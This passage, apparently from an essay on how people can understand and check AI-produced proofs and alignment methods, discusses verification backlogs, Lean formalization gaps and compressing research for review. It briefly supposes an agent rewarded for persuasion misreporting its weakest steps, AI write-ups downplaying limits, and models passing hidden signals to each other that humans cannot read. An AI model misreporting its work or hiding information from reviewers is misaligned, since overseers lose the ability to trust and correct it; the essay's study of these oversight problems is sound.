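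A manager who has only a top-level grasp of an AI-designed method needs to know which lemma is weak, and she may not be able to tell from a smoothly written report. She could ask the agent to mark the steps it was least sure of and list the versions that failed. But an agent rewarded for convincing her might mark the wrong steps.

Tao proposes that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, correct, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain should be considered incomplete even if a computer has verified it. The case for such a rule is stronger in alignment than in mathematics, because an alignment method may work in every test and still fail on the next model, whereas a proved theorem stays true even if nobody understands it.

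### Proofs that are waiting for readers

The delays that Tao describes have already begun. A website that collects problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős has dozens of AI-generated proofs. Many are probably correct, but no expert has offered to check and vouch for a substantial number of them. Several of the people who submitted proofs have said they aren't qualified to do this themselves.

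The most famous case is OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If correct, it shows that a smooth flow under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Gamburd reports that about 10,000 AI agents produced the proof in 88 hours. It has 166 pages and 616,000 lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. When Gamburd wrote, soon after the announcement on 8 September 2026, nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof.

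A proof can involve AI and still be easy to explain. The mathematicians Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had spent a year on the same problem and made progress with the help of AI and Lean. Buckmaster explained their main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

OpenAI has since released more than 700 further AI-generated manuscripts. *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* (Cosme Llópez, 2026) reports that several of OpenAI's results still await verification, and that some of the Lean versions appear to prove less than the manuscripts claim. The share of new mathematics preprints whose authors disclosed a substantial contribution from AI also rose, from 1.4% to 14.1% between March and late August 2026.

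Computer checking of proofs has also sped up. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its agents had translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean after eleven days of mostly autonomous work. But a computer can check only that a proof establishes its formal statement, and someone still has to decide whether that statement means what people intended. In Cosme Llópez's case, agents took a couple of nights to translate a whole bachelor's thesis and part of a research paper, but the thesis's author and supervisor had yet to check the result in detail.

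Park (2026), in *The Wandering Must Continue*, makes the same point about statements and also separates a certificate from understanding. Anyone can confirm that the numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 by adding them one at a time. To see why, write the list forwards and then backwards underneath. Each of the hundred columns adds up to 101, so

$$2 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 100 \times 101$$

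The second method also gives the answer for lists of any other length, while the first only confirms the answer for this one. Park suggests paying mathematicians to spend time at research institutes working out and simplifying machine-produced proofs. They would be required to produce only an explanation.

The invented cure for flattery has the same gap between a statement and its meaning. A program could correctly certify that "the grader's score fell below 10%" even if the grader recognised only compliments. Alignment researchers could pay people to study important AI-designed methods in the way Park proposes, and those people should look for this gap first.

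### What AI papers leave out

The way AI systems present their results may add to the delay. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) compared AI accounts of results on 11 mathematical problems with 58 human papers on the same problems. Statistical models scored each text by its wording. For example, the model that scored attention to limits was trained on papers that discussed many limitations and on ordinary papers. Ding then compared each AI account with up to five human papers of similar length. The differences are in standard deviations of the human papers' scores.

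| Emphasis of the text | AI score minus human score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Settling the problem | +1.01 | 0.05 to 2.08 |
| Connecting different fields | +0.86 | 0.17 to 1.46 |
| Extending the result to other cases | −0.12 | −0.50 to 0.23 |
| Stating assumptions and limits | −0.72 | −1.27 to −0.19 |
| Raising further questions | −1.09 | −1.90 to −0.39 |
| Explaining the method | −1.18 | −1.85 to −0.53 |

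Some of these differences probably come from the choice of papers. The human papers dealt with problems that AI systems later claimed to settle or advance, so they claimed less and left more questions open. The scores also measure only how a text presents its result, not whether a proof is correct or whether readers understood it.

Even so, these texts put less emphasis on what someone relying on an AI-designed method would need. A reviewer needs to know a method's assumptions and limits to predict where it fails, and needs a good account of the method to explain why it works. The agents in Anthropic's August 2026 study had to describe their methods in enough detail for someone to repeat them. Developers could also require a section on where each method is expected to stop working, and a reviewer could then test those predictions.

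### How many methods people have to understand

Alignment researchers could face the same backlog as mathematicians. The agents in the August study proposed 1,601 methods. A researcher who needed one working day to understand each would take more than six years to get through them all. But people don't have to understand methods that nobody will use. There were ten failures to fix, so at that pace, studying the best method for each would take two weeks.

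The backlog is therefore worst where people need to know about the whole body of research. An overall safety assessment may draw on hundreds of studies, including the failures. If agents produce 50 relevant papers a week and a team can read ten carefully, then after a year 2,080 papers are unread. Doubling the team would still leave 1,560. Bowkis and colleagues expect such volumes to pressure reviewers to read quickly, which makes them more likely to miss errors.

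They also expect people's role to shrink. At first, people would choose the questions and put together the safety assessment, while agents ran experiments. Later, agents would invent their own measures of success and write more of the assessments, using ideas and structures increasingly unfamiliar to people. People would then judge the results as a funding body does, without having done the research. A flaw in an agent's measure would affect every later study that relied on it.

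### Arguments that nobody can follow

More time would not help if people are incapable of understanding why a method works. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen with alignment methods for superintelligent systems. An argument might use concepts that don't correspond to any human ones, or an agent might rely on a rule of thumb learned from patterns in vast amounts of data. People would then be unable to find a mistake in the reasoning.

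No one has shown that alignment will need such arguments. The methods in the April study were mostly simple, and even the "alien" overlap density can be described in one sentence. The chess study suggests that people can sometimes learn an unfamiliar idea once somebody finds good examples of it. Gamburd distinguishes a proof that nobody has read from one that nobody could read in a lifetime. He puts OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in the first group but expects AI systems to produce the second kind soon, because their training rewards any proof that passes the checker, whether or not a person could follow it.

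Developers could reward agents for choosing methods that people can follow. They would need to measure this carefully, since Wen and colleagues found that rewarding approval can make wrong answers more convincing. A better measure would be whether people, after reading an explanation, can make correct predictions about the method without help. This might mean giving up some methods that work better but that nobody can explain, and how much that would reduce safety is unknown.

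### Compressing a thousand papers into ten

An agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which Bowkis and colleagues call a compactification, so that people would have less to read. A second agent would then try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone. Developers could score the compactification by how accurate those predictions were, and use the score to train agents to produce better compactifications.

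Before people relied on the score, it would need to give much more weight to the findings that would change the decision, and people would have to say in advance which findings those are. Suppose that 990 papers out of 1,000 find nothing wrong with a model and ten find signs of scheming. A compactification that left out the ten would still let the second agent predict 99% of the conclusions correctly.

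A second weakness is that an agent makes the predictions. In subliminal learning, one model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers that look meaningless to people. Training might similarly reward compressed studies that inform another AI system but not a human reader. Developers could guard against this by having people make some of the predictions. If the second agent predicted the original conclusions well and people who had read the same compressed studies did not, the compression would have failed at its main purpose.

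Researchers could try this now with subjects that experts already understand. Bowkis and colleagues propose tasks that specialists can judge well and other people can't, so the specialists' answers can be used to check everyone else's. One group of non-specialists could read a compressed version of the research, while another spent the same time on a selection of the original papers. Both groups would then judge new claims in the field and say how confident they were. If the first group became more confident but no more accurate, the compressed version would have only made them feel that they understood.
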